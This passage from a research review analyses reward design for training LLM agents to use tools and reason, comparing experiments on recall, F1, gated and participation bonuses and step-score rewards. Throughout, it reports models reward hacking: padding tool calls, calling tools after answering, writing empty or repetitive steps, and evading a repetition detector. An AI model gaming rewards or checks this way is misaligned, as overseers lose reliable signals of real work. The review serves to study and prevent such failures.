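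*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) also warns that rewarding recall alone encourages extra calls, and it adds a penalty for exceeding a call budget. Removing that penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about nine points.

### Precision without recall

A reward for precision alone fails in the opposite direction. *ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared recall, precision and F1 as rewards for an agent that answers questions made up of several subtasks, using the same starting model, data and training method each time. The agents could take up to 32 turns, twice as many as the chemistry agent.

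If a question has *n* subtasks and the agent solves *k* of them in *c* calls, recall is *k*/*n* and precision is *k*/*c*. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the F1 reward simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n+c}.$$

An agent that solves three subtasks in three calls gets an F1 of 1. If it needs nine calls, its F1 falls to 6/12, or 0.5, but its recall is still 1. Precision doesn't account for unsolved subtasks, so an agent that solves one of the three in a single call and then stops has a precision of 1.

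Under the recall reward, the number of turns rose quickly, and attempts became so long that training grew unstable and collapsed. Under the precision reward, the number of turns fell sharply, the agent became too cautious for tasks with several steps, and training collapsed later on. Training with the F1 reward stayed stable. Tian and colleagues plot the number of turns but don't state the figures, so the size of the increase can't be compared with the chemistry result. The collapse also makes the harm harder to interpret, because very long attempts can destabilize training even when their calls are useful.

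The models trained with F1 improved while taking almost the same number of steps. Reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark from 48.5% to 58.1%, while its steps per subtask went from 3.1 to 3.2. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 52.1% to 64.3%, and its steps per subtask stayed at 3.1.

F1 works this well only with suitable training tasks. The agent performed worst when Tian and colleagues offered it only the tools that a question required, because it never had to reject a tool that looked plausible but was wrong. Adding random tools from other subjects helped, and adding a mixture of similar and dissimilar tools helped more.

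The formula also shows when F1 could stop an agent too early. If another call has a chance *q* of solving one more subtask, the expected score after making it is 2(*k* + *q*)/(*n* + *c* + 1). Looking one call ahead, this is an improvement only if

$$q > \frac{k}{n+c},$$

which is half the agent's current F1. An agent that has solved two of three subtasks in two calls has an F1 of 0.8, so it gains from a third call only if that call has more than a 40% chance of success. Suppose the last subtask needs a search that works one time in ten. Searching until it succeeds would give an average F1 of about 0.53, so the agent does better to leave the subtask unsolved. Under recall, any chance above zero would justify another search. For tasks in which a good search usually takes many attempts, plain F1 may therefore discourage exactly the persistence that a designer wants.

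### Removing the gate on correct answers

Both of these comparisons require knowing which calls or subtasks a question needs. A gated bonus requires only a way to check the final answer. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the gate is removed.

They trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better, so that it could be used to score or select other models' work. It could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical papers before deciding. A correct judgement earned 1, and choosing an appropriate search tool added up to 0.5, but only if the judgement was correct. They then trained versions with other rewards:

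- With the reward for correct judgements alone, the model avoided its tools, wrote shorter responses and became less accurate. Hu and colleagues call this "lazy searching".
- With the tool reward paid regardless of the judgement, it searched excessively during both training and testing.
- With the gate in place and the weight of the tool reward doubled, accuracy did not change significantly.

Hu and colleagues give no search counts for the first two versions, so these results show the direction of the change but not its size. They report an accuracy of 89.6% for the doubled weight and 86.9% for the original reward. Their main results list 91.3% for the original model on what appear to be the same three test sets, and they don't explain why this differs from 86.9%. A weak effect of the weight is still what we would expect from the arithmetic of GRPO.

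The version without the gate may have differed in another way. Hu and colleagues describe the tool reward as 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an incorrect one, but they report that the total reward without the gate ranged from −0.5 to 1.5. That range implies a tool reward between −0.5 and 0.5. A wrong judgement with the right tool would then have earned 0.5, the same as a right judgement with the wrong tool. If those figures are right, the version without the gate also penalized choosing the wrong tool, so the excessive searching can't be attributed to the gate's removal alone.

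The gate is fairly weak in this task, because a model that guesses between the two answers would be right half the time and collect the tool reward each time it was, even if it ignored everything it found. A correct judgement doesn't prove that the search contributed to it, a problem that *Proof-of-Use* tries to address.

Learning to search did seem to help here. Hu and colleagues took an existing judge model that uses no tools and trained it further on their data. It reached 68.0%, about 23 points below their own model, although the two also differed in other parts of their training.

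*OPENREWARD* found that an outcome reward alone led to too little searching, but *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that an outcome reward was enough. That study trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine and added a reward for retrieving relevant results. Raising the weight of the added reward lowered final accuracy, and the paper concludes that the outcome reward already teaches the agent to write good queries. The difference between the two tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. A judge choosing between two answers can often guess correctly without searching, but an agent asked for an obscure fact has little chance of guessing it.

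### Rewarding the first search

A participation bonus should be safer than a recall reward because it adds nothing for a second search. Song and colleagues used a participation bonus of 0.5 in R1-Searcher, but only in the first stage of training.

The agent learned to search, but it went on to search a great deal. In a follow-up paper, *R1-Searcher++* (2025), Song and colleagues compared it with a new version that first went through supervised training. The new version searched little at first. Its search count dipped slightly, rose as it learned that searching brought higher rewards, and then levelled off. The original agent searched far more, although its reward stopped improving early, which Song and colleagues interpret as relying too much on the search engine. The new version was more accurate, and it made fewer searches both on questions it got right and on those it got wrong.

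This comparison doesn't show that the bonus caused the extra searches. The two agents differed in several parts of their training, and the bonus was 0.5 whether the agent searched once or five times. The bonus can explain why the agent searched at all, but it could explain why the agent searched so often only indirectly. The agent might have formed a habit of searching that the later reward didn't correct, since a reward for answers doesn't penalize unneeded searches. Testing this would require training the same agent with and without the first stage and counting its searches after the second stage.

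Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, came closer to such a test. They penalized an attempt by 0.1 if it contained no search and by another 0.1 if it contained no answer. The search penalty works like a participation bonus of 0.1, because both create the same difference in reward between searching once and not searching. They added both penalties to a reward for word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. This reward is also called F1, but it doesn't depend on the number of calls.

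Without the penalties, training tended to collapse because the agent stopped answering. A missing answer and a wrong answer both earned zero, so it had no reason to prefer trying. The penalties stopped the collapse and raised accuracy, measured as the share of answers that matched the reference exactly:

| Reward | 7-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 39.1% | 28.8% |
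| Exact match | 42.2% | 29.7% |
| Word overlap with both penalties | 42.9% | 32.1% |

In these results, a small activity requirement accompanied better answers, but that doesn't show that the search penalty caused the improvement. Xu and colleagues always combined the penalty for not searching with the penalty for not answering, and the failure they diagnosed was a lack of answers. In a separate comparison using the exact-match reward, the smaller model settled on exactly one search per question. If it did the same here, the penalty for not searching would almost never have applied, and the penalty for not answering would account for nearly all of the model's gain.

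### How much agents search without a bonus

Search counts can differ widely even when the reward is the same. Xu and colleagues trained their larger model with three reinforcement-learning methods, each time rewarding only exact answers. The methods were GRPO; PPO, which uses a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going; and REINFORCE, an older, simpler method that uses the reward directly.

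| Method | Searches, simple questions | Accuracy, simple questions | Searches, all questions | Accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.96 | 52.0% | 1.97 | 42.2% |
| GRPO | 1.03 | 51.2% | 1.44 | 43.3% |
| REINFORCE | 1.02 | 52.0% | 1.35 | 43.7% |

On simple questions, which usually need one fact, the agent trained with PPO made almost twice as many searches as the one trained with REINFORCE and was no more accurate. The PPO agent also searched about as often on simple questions as on those that combine several facts. Xu and colleagues think that PPO's second network scored attempts too inaccurately to discourage redundant searches. The agent got no bonus for searching, so its extra searches were wasteful but not padding.

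If two published agents were trained with different methods, a difference of one search per question is therefore weak evidence about their rewards. Even within one method, outcome rewards can leave the number of searches unstable. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025), an agent trained with PPO used its turns excessively or erratically until the experimenters added a small penalty for searching.

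This background doesn't weaken the chemistry result much, because that experiment used the same model, training method and questions for all four rewards, and the difference was at least twelve calls per question.

### Rewarding persistence

The best evidence for rewarding extra searches comes from *ReZero* (2025), which rewarded an agent for trying another search after its first. The baseline agent had rewards for correctness, format and finding the right passage. The other agent had the same rewards plus one for retrying, which counted only if the attempt then produced a final answer. Over 1,000 training steps, accuracy on held-out material peaked at 46.88% with the retry reward and at 25.00% without it.

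That is a large gain from one added reward, and it fits the argument that an agent may need a bonus before it practises a skill. But the percentages equal 15/32 and 8/32, so the test may have used only a few dozen questions, and the highest point of a noisy accuracy curve can be partly luck. The accuracy figures also don't show how many of the retries were useful, because an agent could retry productively on hard questions, pad on easy ones, and still become more accurate.

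The results of *ReZero* and the recall experiments are consistent because the agents behaved differently before training. The *ReZero* agent gave up too soon on questions where the first query could fail, so rewarding retries led to more correct answers. The chemistry agent already made about the right number of calls, and rewarding more activity ruined its performance.

Persistence should matter most in much longer searches, but the evidence there is weaker. Nong and colleagues used a gated bonus that grows with each call up to thirty, and improved a nine-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks, from 51.1% to 59.8%, from 32.0% to 35.9%, and from 36.4% to 38.5%. The trained model also wrote less, about 6,100 tokens per attempt compared with 9,900 before training, so the bonus didn't lead to longer reasoning. These counts exclude text returned by tools and are a poor measure of the number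 of calls.

The bonus was only one of several changes. The controlled ablations that Nong and colleagues list among their contributions tested changes to the context, the text that the model can take into account at once. They raised its limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and replaced older search results with short markers. The larger limit alone raised the share of attempts with a valid answer from 67.0% to 99.9%. With the larger limit in place, the reward curve was flat when older results were kept and rose when they were replaced. An agent that never answers on a long task may have run out of context, so a test of an activity bonus has to keep both the context limit and the training method fixed.

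The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest results come from questions that need only a few calls. A larger model might recognize sooner that it has enough information to answer, but it might also learn sooner to pad its calls if the reward favors padding.

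## Experiments that reward looking at images with tools

An agent asked about an image has the whole image from the start. Cropping, zooming or rotating only gives it a better view, so it can answer many questions without a tool, whereas an agent looking for an obscure fact usually has to search for it. Designers have often responded by rewarding the agent for using a tool at least once, which makes these experiments the closest published match to a participation requirement.

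### A bonus that stops at a floor

Su and colleagues used a bonus that depends on how often the model already uses its tools. Their model can zoom into an image or select frames from a video. The reward for one attempt is

$$r' = r + \alpha\,\max(H - s,\;0)\,u + \beta\,\min(N - n,\;0).$$

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *s* is the share of attempts at the same question that use a tool, *u* is 1 if this attempt uses a tool and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of operations in this attempt. In the experiments, the floor *H* is 0.3, the limit *N* is one operation, α is 0.5 and β is 0.05.

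Suppose one attempt in ten uses a tool, so that *s* is 0.1. That attempt earns a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.1. A second operation would reduce the bonus by 0.05, and a third would reduce it to zero. The rule therefore doesn't reward padding an attempt with more than one operation. But it doesn't require a correct answer, so one pointless operation earns the same bonus as one useful one.

The bonus shrinks as more attempts use a tool, and vanishes once their share reaches the floor. GRPO hides the shrinking, because it magnifies small differences in reward. If all ten answers are correct and no attempt uses more than one operation, the advantages are:

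| Attempts that use a tool | Bonus for each | Advantage with a tool | Advantage without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.10 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.05 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 3 or more of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pressure to use a tool is strong just below the floor and absent above it.

Before this training, the model went through a supervised warm-up on 7,500 worked examples. Some of these contained a deliberate mistake, such as a crop of the wrong region, followed by a correction. Su and colleagues tested versions that lacked one ingredient each:

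| Version | Small details in large images | Counting | Video | Infographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 |
| No tool bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 |
| No examples of corrected mistakes | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 |
| No warm-up | 81.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| Warm-up only | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 |

The bonus was worth about 2.5 points on average. Without it, the model stopped using tools entirely. With it, tool use fell for about 50 training steps, stayed level for about 150, and then climbed to roughly 80% of attempts. Attempts that used tools were at first less accurate than those that didn't, but the gap narrowed as training went on, as designers hope it will when they add an activity bonus.

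The same experiments also produced clear padding. The version that had never seen a corrected mistake used its tools more at first, but its operations increasingly failed. It ignored the error messages, answered from what it had already seen, and still received the bonus. In one published example, after failing to select video frames, the model writes that there was an issue, describes the scene from its original view and answers. This version scored about two points lower on average than the one with a full warm-up and no bonus. No version lacked both the bonus and the corrected mistakes, so it isn't clear how much of the difference the bonus caused.

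A bonus this small also can't keep a model using a tool that it uses very badly. Before any training, attempts with a tool were right 23.2% of the time, compared with 49.5% for attempts without one, and two in five attempts with a tool produced an error. Su and colleagues sample eight attempts per question, so the largest bonus an attempt can earn is 0.5 × (0.3 − 1/8), or about 0.09, which is about a third of what would offset the lost accuracy. In the version without a warm-up, tool use fell from about 20% to zero.

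### Paying for a tool only when the answer is right

The gated bonus that Zheng and colleagues used for DeepEyes has no floor, so any correct answer with at least one tool call earns it. *Diversity Over Frequency* describes a test of this bonus on questions about three-dimensional relationships in photographs, such as which of two objects a man is facing. Zooming in can help with these questions, but the answers also depend on the whole scene.

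The experimenters started from Mini-o3, a seven-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to zoom. It answered 54.5% of the test questions correctly. They trained it further on 1,200 questions. At the start of this training, the model used the zoom tool in about 20% of its attempts.

| Training | Attempts with a zoom at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | about 2% | 59.2% |
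| The same, with zooming banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Gated bonus for zooming | 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy term, no bonus | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy term, with zooming banned | 0% | 57.8% |

With the bonus, the model zoomed in during every attempt and gained 0.7 points over plain training. Even that gain may not be real, because a second model scored the answers, and its scores differed from those of human checkers on 8 of 128 sampled answers from the bonus-trained model and 3 of 128 from the plainly trained one. On a separate test of depth perception, Mini-o3's score fell from 77.6% to 76.7% after plain training and to 74.5% after training with the bonus.

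The plainly trained model did almost as well as the bonus-trained model with hardly any zooms, so by that comparison most of the bonus-trained model's zooms were padding. However, the experimenters didn't take the tool away from the bonus-trained model, so it may have come to rely on zooming for answers it could otherwise have learned to give directly.

The extra zooms also added little variety. Partway through training, the experimenters sampled 50 attempts per question and measured how much the cropped regions overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions). The bonus-trained model made about three times as many crops per question as the plainly trained one, but the average overlap was almost the same, at 0.557 and 0.554. The bonus-trained model kept cropping the same conspicuous part of the picture. Its written reasoning also became shorter as training went on.

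The entropy term rewarded higher entropy whenever it fell below a target. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, and it is low when the model nearly always writes the same thing. Used without a reward for zooming, the term reduced the overlap between crops to 0.494 and raised accuracy to 62.9%, even though the model still gradually stopped zooming. Accuracy was 62.5% when the term was used for only the first 60 of 100 steps.

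When the experimenters banned zooming, the entropy term didn't help at all. The five-point gap between the two entropy runs is the paper's best evidence that tools can act as "scaffolding", meaning that the model benefits from having explored with them during training even if it hardly uses them afterwards. Without the entropy term, the gap is only 1.1 points. The reported scores somewhat overstate the entropy term's benefit, because 62.9% is the best score that the entropy run with zooming reached at any time, while 59.2% is where the plain run levelled off. A repeat with medical images and a wider set of tools gave the same order with smaller gaps: 46.3% for plain training, 47.2% with the bonus and 48.8% with the entropy term.

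The experimenters also tried Su and colleagues' bonus with its original settings. Tool use rose to nearly 100% within 20 training steps, even though the bonus stops at 30%, and accuracy again improved only marginally. A likely reason is that the bonus strengthens the habit of using tools on questions where few attempts use one, and the model carries that habit over to every other question. The bonus does nothing to weaken the habit on questions above the 30% floor.

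Tool use can evidently rise far above the floor even when the tools add very little, so the similar rise during training in Su and colleagues' model doesn't show that its tools had become useful. The gain of 2.5 points is better evidence. Su and colleagues also tested their model mainly on fine detail, where zooming should help most.

### Answering first and calling the tool afterwards

Giving a tool-use bonus only when the answer is correct doesn't ensure that the agent calls the tool before answering. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to zoom, rotate, flip and draw on images, and used the DeepEyes bonus as one of their comparisons. In their version the bonus was 1, equal to the reward for a correct answer. The agent often wrote its answer and only then called a tool. Such a call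 can't have helped to produce the answer, but it still received the bonus. They give examples of this but don't count how often it happened.

The bonus helped where the tool was necessary. On documents the experimenters had rotated or flipped, the score rose from 62.6 with a reward for answers alone to 71.1 with the bonus. On two high-resolution image tests, where the agent was already doing well, scores fell from 89.5 to 80.3 and from 92.2 to 84.3. The number of calls rose only modestly from about one per question, as one would expect when only the first call earns the bonus.

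Dong and colleagues' own method trains the agent to use tools before training it to answer questions. For the first 200 training steps, the agent gets tasks such as zooming in to find a cup and reporting which zoom shows it, and its reward depends on how well its operations match a known target. For the next 200 steps, it gets ordinary questions and is rewarded for correct answers in the right format, but not for using tools.

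They tested two ways of scoring the operations in the first stage. One uses the highest score in the attempt. If an agent makes five crops that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, it earns 0.7, and a sixth crop can raise that score but not lower it. The other scores only the image the agent names in its answer, so the same agent earns 0.7 if it names the third crop and nothing if it names the fifth.

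Rewarding the best result anywhere led to very many calls, a large share of them redundant. Dong and colleagues say this is because it rewards any call, useful or not, but the formula is closer to the recall reward in the chemistry experiment, because extra tries are not penalized. Rewarding only the named image led to few calls and, in their view, too little exploration. The full method averages the two rewards.

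| Training | Mean of eleven test scores |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 64.3 |
| Correct answers and the gated bonus | 63.4 |
| Correct answers and both tool scores, in one stage | 62.3 |
| Two stages, best result anywhere | 64.0 |
| Two stages, named image only | 64.1 |
| Two stages, both tool scores | 67.8 |

After the tool reward ended, the agent still made three to five tool calls per question, compared with about one for the agent rewarded only for answers. An early activity reward can therefore leave a lasting habit. Some of those calls may not be useful, because a reward for correct answers doesn't penalise needless ones. The extra stage of training may account for some of the two-stage agents' gain, although two of the three did no better than the agent rewarded only for answers.

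The number of tool calls was a poor guide to their value. When the experimenters became more lenient towards crops with too much background, calls rose from 2.1 to 3.2 per question and accuracy on a visual search test rose from 42.9% to 46.3%. When they removed upright documents from the first stage, so that the agent always had to correct the orientation, calls fell from 7.0 to 4.3 and the score on rotated documents rose from 67.1 to 79.4.

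### Rewards for particular operations

*Thinking with Programming Vision* describes a more detailed reward for an agent that writes code to edit images. Each training question comes with a list of the operations it requires, such as rotating the image by 90 degrees and then cropping it to a certain region. The required operations share a reward of 1. The agent earns the share for a rotation or flip only the first time it gets that operation right. For a crop, it earns credit for any improvement in the overlap with the target region. If three successive crops have overlaps of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.65, the agent earns credit for 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05.

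Rewarding only improvement prevents the agent from earning the same reward twice. But another crop could never lower the reward, so the agent kept cropping long after it had settled on the right answer, to gain a little more overlap. It also tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn, even if the first had already fixed the image, and rotated images that were already upright. In one published example, the agent turns the image upright on its first call, but keeps going, spoils the image and answers the question incorrectly.

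The experimenters added three penalties, each of which subtracts 0.5:

- The turn penalty applies if the agent uses more than one tool turn beyond the number of required operations.
- The poor-reasoning penalty applies if the answer is right but the agent's crop has an overlap of less than 0.1 with the target region.
- The inappropriate-use penalty applies if the agent rotates or flips an image that needs no tools.

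Suppose a question requires one rotation and the agent can't tell which. If it tries all three, it is sure to earn the 1 for the right rotation but loses 0.5 for exceeding the limit of two turns. That is still better than not trying. An agent that gets the rotation right at once keeps the full 1 and would only lose 0.5 by rotating further. In this case, the penalty removes the incentive to pad and leaves some incentive to explore.

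Removing the penalties lowered the seven-billion-parameter model's score from 60.1 to 55.9 on a test that requires several tools, and from 83.7 to 71.2 on a test of small details. The latter score was below the 74.6 that the original model had scored before any of this training. Removing the rewards for tool use instead lowered the scores to 50.7 and 78.5, respectively. The rewards therefore helped most when the task required several operations. When cropping was optional, the agent did better with no tool reward than with a tool reward and no penalties. The experimenters removed all three penalties together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

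The researchers also wanted the agent to discover useful operations that weren't on the list, such as raising the contrast of a blurry image, so they compared the eight attempts at each question. Correct attempts that used an optional tool earn a bonus if attempts with the tool are correct more often than those without it, and at most one attempt without it succeeds. The bonus equals the difference in accuracy. If three of five attempts with the tool are correct and one of three without it, the bonus is 0.6 − 0.33, or 0.27, which adds about 0.05 to the reward after weighting.

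This rewards usefulness more directly than a flat bonus, but eight attempts is a very small sample. If the tool made no difference and every attempt had a 20% chance of being right, the same split of five attempts and three would still earn the tool's users the bonus on about 45% of questions by luck. They also face no penalty when the comparison goes against them. The reward includes a separate bonus for any correct attempt with an optional tool, whether or not the comparison favours it, which is an ordinary gated bonus with the usual incentive to pad. Tests of whether a particular call was needed are meant to avoid this problem.

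### When zero calls earn full marks

A reward meant to prevent padding can lead a model to stop using its tools altogether. *S1-VL* (2026) reports that this happened when ScienceOne AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model for scientific images. The original reward gave a weight of 0.5 to a correct answer, 0.3 to consistency and 0.2 to efficient tool use. An attempt with no tool calls or one call got the full efficiency score, and each further call lowered it.

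The efficiency score did not reward one call more than none, and the consistency score could favor making none. For an attempt without tools, the consistency score depended on whether the reasoning supported the answer. After a crop, half of it depended on whether the cropped image contained enough information to answer the question. A correct, well-reasoned answer without a tool earned 1 (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2), while the same answer after a poor crop earned 0.85. If the model could answer a question without a tool, calling one could lower the reward but not raise it.

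ScienceOne AI then changed the efficiency score to zero for attempts without a tool call and added a participation bonus. Together, the two terms give nothing for no calls, 0.20 for one, about 0.16 for four and 0.10 for eight, the most calls allowed. A single call earns the most, but even eight earn more than none, including on questions that need no tool. The paper describes a rule that cuts the whole reward to zero if the answer is wrong, but the printed formula doesn't include it. Without that rule, attempts with wrong answers can still earn the bonus.

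According to the paper, the model no longer abandoned its tools. Its evidence is a steadier reward during training, which is weak support because the new reward is higher whenever the model makes a call. The paper gives no call counts, so the model could have gone from making too few calls to making too many. This stage of training raised accuracy on one set of high-resolution images from 86.4% to 91.4%, but that is the effect of the whole stage, not the bonus alone.

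*S1-VL* also describes a model that evidently learned to overuse tools by imitation, before reinforcement learning began. In the supervised stage, ScienceOne AI removed image operations from worked examples where they had contributed little. When it left them in, the model called tools more often on questions that didn't need them, and its galaxy classification score fell from 42.5 to 34.7.

### Scaffolding or empty calls

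According to the scaffolding argument, practice with a tool improves the model itself. One way to check this is to train a model with tools and then test it without them. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* reports such tests at 21 points during training for two models that could crop and zoom, only one of which had been trained on the tool before.

They divide the effect of having a tool into four parts. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without a tool. With a zoom tool available, it corrects five of its mistakes by zooming and two more without zooming. It also loses three correct answers after zooming and one without zooming. The net gain is 5 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 3 correct answers.

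A model can lose accuracy even when it doesn't zoom, because the tool's description in the prompt can itself distract it. In an artificial test before training, the experimenters described the tool to the models but didn't let them use it. Accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6% for the model new to the tool and from 53.0% to 40.0% for the other model.

The main experiments rewarded only correct answers. Most of the improvement also appeared when the models had no tools. Changes in the tool's effect made up 30% of the total change in accuracy for one model and 22% for the other. Errors caused by the tool fell steadily. Corrections by zooming rose early and then levelled off in the model new to the tool, and declined in the other. Both models had mainly learned not to be misled by the tool. In a side experiment, a small gated bonus for calling the tool mostly changed how often the models called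 it, and didn't lead to lasting progress on questions they couldn't solve without the tool.

The experimenters also trained both models without access to tools. When tested without tools, these versions did about as well as the ones trained with them (64.4% against 63.6% for one model, and 67.8% against 68.1% for the other). On these tasks, practice with the tool had no noticeable scaffolding effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict *Diversity Over Frequency*, where the effect was also small under plain training and reached five points only with the entropy term. But the evidence for a large effect comes from only one kind of task and one training recipe.

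Both readings of activity bonuses can be right, because they concern different stages of training. A bonus can keep a model practising until it becomes competent, as Su and colleagues' results suggest, and then keep rewarding calls the model no longer needs. If so, designers should tie the bonus to the quality of the operation while the model is learning, then withdraw it once the skill is established. Dong and colleagues' two-stage method does both. However, none of these experiments switched off a plain participation bonus partway through training and compared the result with leaving it on.

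More tool use could still help on some questions. For the model new to the tool, the experimenters examined questions from three tests that it got wrong both before and after training, with or without the tool. In 271 of 370 cases, it hadn't zoomed. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged that the model should have zoomed 82 times. In the 99 cases where it did zoom, it cropped the wrong place 52 times and misread a good crop 37 times. A flat bonus gives the model no information about which questions need a closer look or where to look, and it is just as large when the model zooms on a question it could have answered at a glance.

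## Experiments that reward reasoning steps, sub-agents and messages

A designer can have a second model judge each action instead of giving every action the same bonus. Researchers have often tried this on written reasoning, using a process reward model that scores every step of a solution, usually by estimating whether the step is correct. These scores can direct the update to the step that went wrong, whereas basic GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same advantage. But if training adds up the scores, the agent can increase its reward just by writing more steps.

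### Adding up step scores

Three steps that each score 0.9 add up to 2.7, and six such steps add up to 5.4. The minimum score is 0.9 in both cases.

| Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Six at 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Three at 0.9 and three at 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

Any step that scores above zero raises the sum, even if it is much worse than the others. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

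In an early experiment, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The reward was 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of the step scores, each at most 1, so six steps scoring 0.9 added more to the reward than a correct answer did. The model learned to write many short, pointless steps, some of them just a word or an emoji. In one example, where the question asks for the tenth term of a sequence, the first five steps score between 0.93 and 0.98. The last few, which include "ready" and "nothing", score only 0.12 to 0.20, but each still adds to the total, which reaches 146.42. The correct answer can account for only 5 of that, so the attempt must have had more than 140 steps.

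The scorer's training may have contributed. A model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step was labeled correct if any completion reached the right answer. An empty step after several sound ones will usually pass this test because the model can still reach the right answer from there.

They proposed two fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score *s* and caps the result at zero:

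$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.2 loses 0.7, so the agent can't gain by adding steps. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the rewards are 0.1, −0.15, 0.95 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the intermediate scores cancel, much as they do in potential-based shaping. The total would be the same however many steps followed the first.

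| Reward | Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is the accuracy after the first of five passes through the training data, and accuracy fell further after that. The fixes prevented the damage, but even the best version scored less than one point higher than rewarding correct answers alone. A constant penalty for each step did not reliably fix the problem. When Gao and colleagues added repeated steps to correct solutions, the padded versions could still receive a higher reward than the originals after the penalty.

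### Taking the minimum instead

Researchers who use step scores to choose the best of many finished solutions usually rank each solution by its worst step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule in training. They credited every step up to and including the worst one with that step's score, and gave later steps nothing.

Training of a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25 when the reward was the sum. By step 80, the model's average score on five tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum, training was still stable after 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3%, close to the 48.3% of a model rewarded only for correct answers. The sum also led to a different kind of padding, in which the model learned to write plans without solving the problem because its planning steps scored better than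 its attempts at a solution.

Taking the minimum score removes the reward for length, but every further step is another chance of a low score, so the agent may write too little. At training step 270, the model's step scores were still rising but its accuracy fell sharply. It had begun answering with phrases such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The scorer rates each step without access to what follows, so it gave these harmless openings high scores.

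Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by also rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems. The average rose to 53.3%, but nearly all of the gain came from one 40-question test, on which the model got nine more right. The same change added two points with one other starting model and three with another.

Checking answers didn't always prevent repetition, though. In a run with the step scores weighted twice as heavily, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from solutions flagged by a repetition detector didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

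Two surveys, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describe both unnecessary steps and too few steps as known forms of reward hacking.

### Rewarding longer reasoning

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) made the reward depend directly on the length of the reasoning, without scoring its steps, in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model that had already learned by imitation to reason at length. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's reasoning grew past the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell.

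Their new reward always scored correct answers higher than wrong ones. Among correct answers, it scored shorter ones higher. Among wrong answers, it penalised shorter ones more, to encourage the model to think longer when it was unlikely to succeed.

A model can exploit this last rule by filling space. Suppose that filling the available length costs a correct answer *a* and saves a wrong answer *b*, while the chance *p* of being right stays the same. Filling it increases the expected reward if

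$$p < \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If *a* and *b* are equal, padding increases the expected reward on any question the model gets right less than half the time. This kind of length reward should therefore cause padding on hard questions, whereas a gated quota should cause it mostly on easy ones.

The results fit this prediction. At first the new reward stabilised reasoning length and improved accuracy. With more training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The lower the accuracy during training, the stronger the pressure to write longer reasoning and the more the model repeated itself.

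They then added a penalty for repeated word sequences, which worked best when they applied it to the repeated words rather than the whole attempt. The model's reasoning became shorter and its test results improved. In another variant, they rewarded longer correct answers more than shorter ones, and the length grew very rapidly.

### Paying an agent to delegate

An agent that can start sub-agents has another kind of activity to inflate. Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describes a model that can act as an orchestrator, which divides a task among sub-agents that work at the same time. According to Kimi's announcement, it can run up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 tool calls. Training changes only the orchestrator and leaves the sub-agents fixed. The reward has three terms:

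$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, the second for the share of subtasks they finish, and the third for the quality of the final result.

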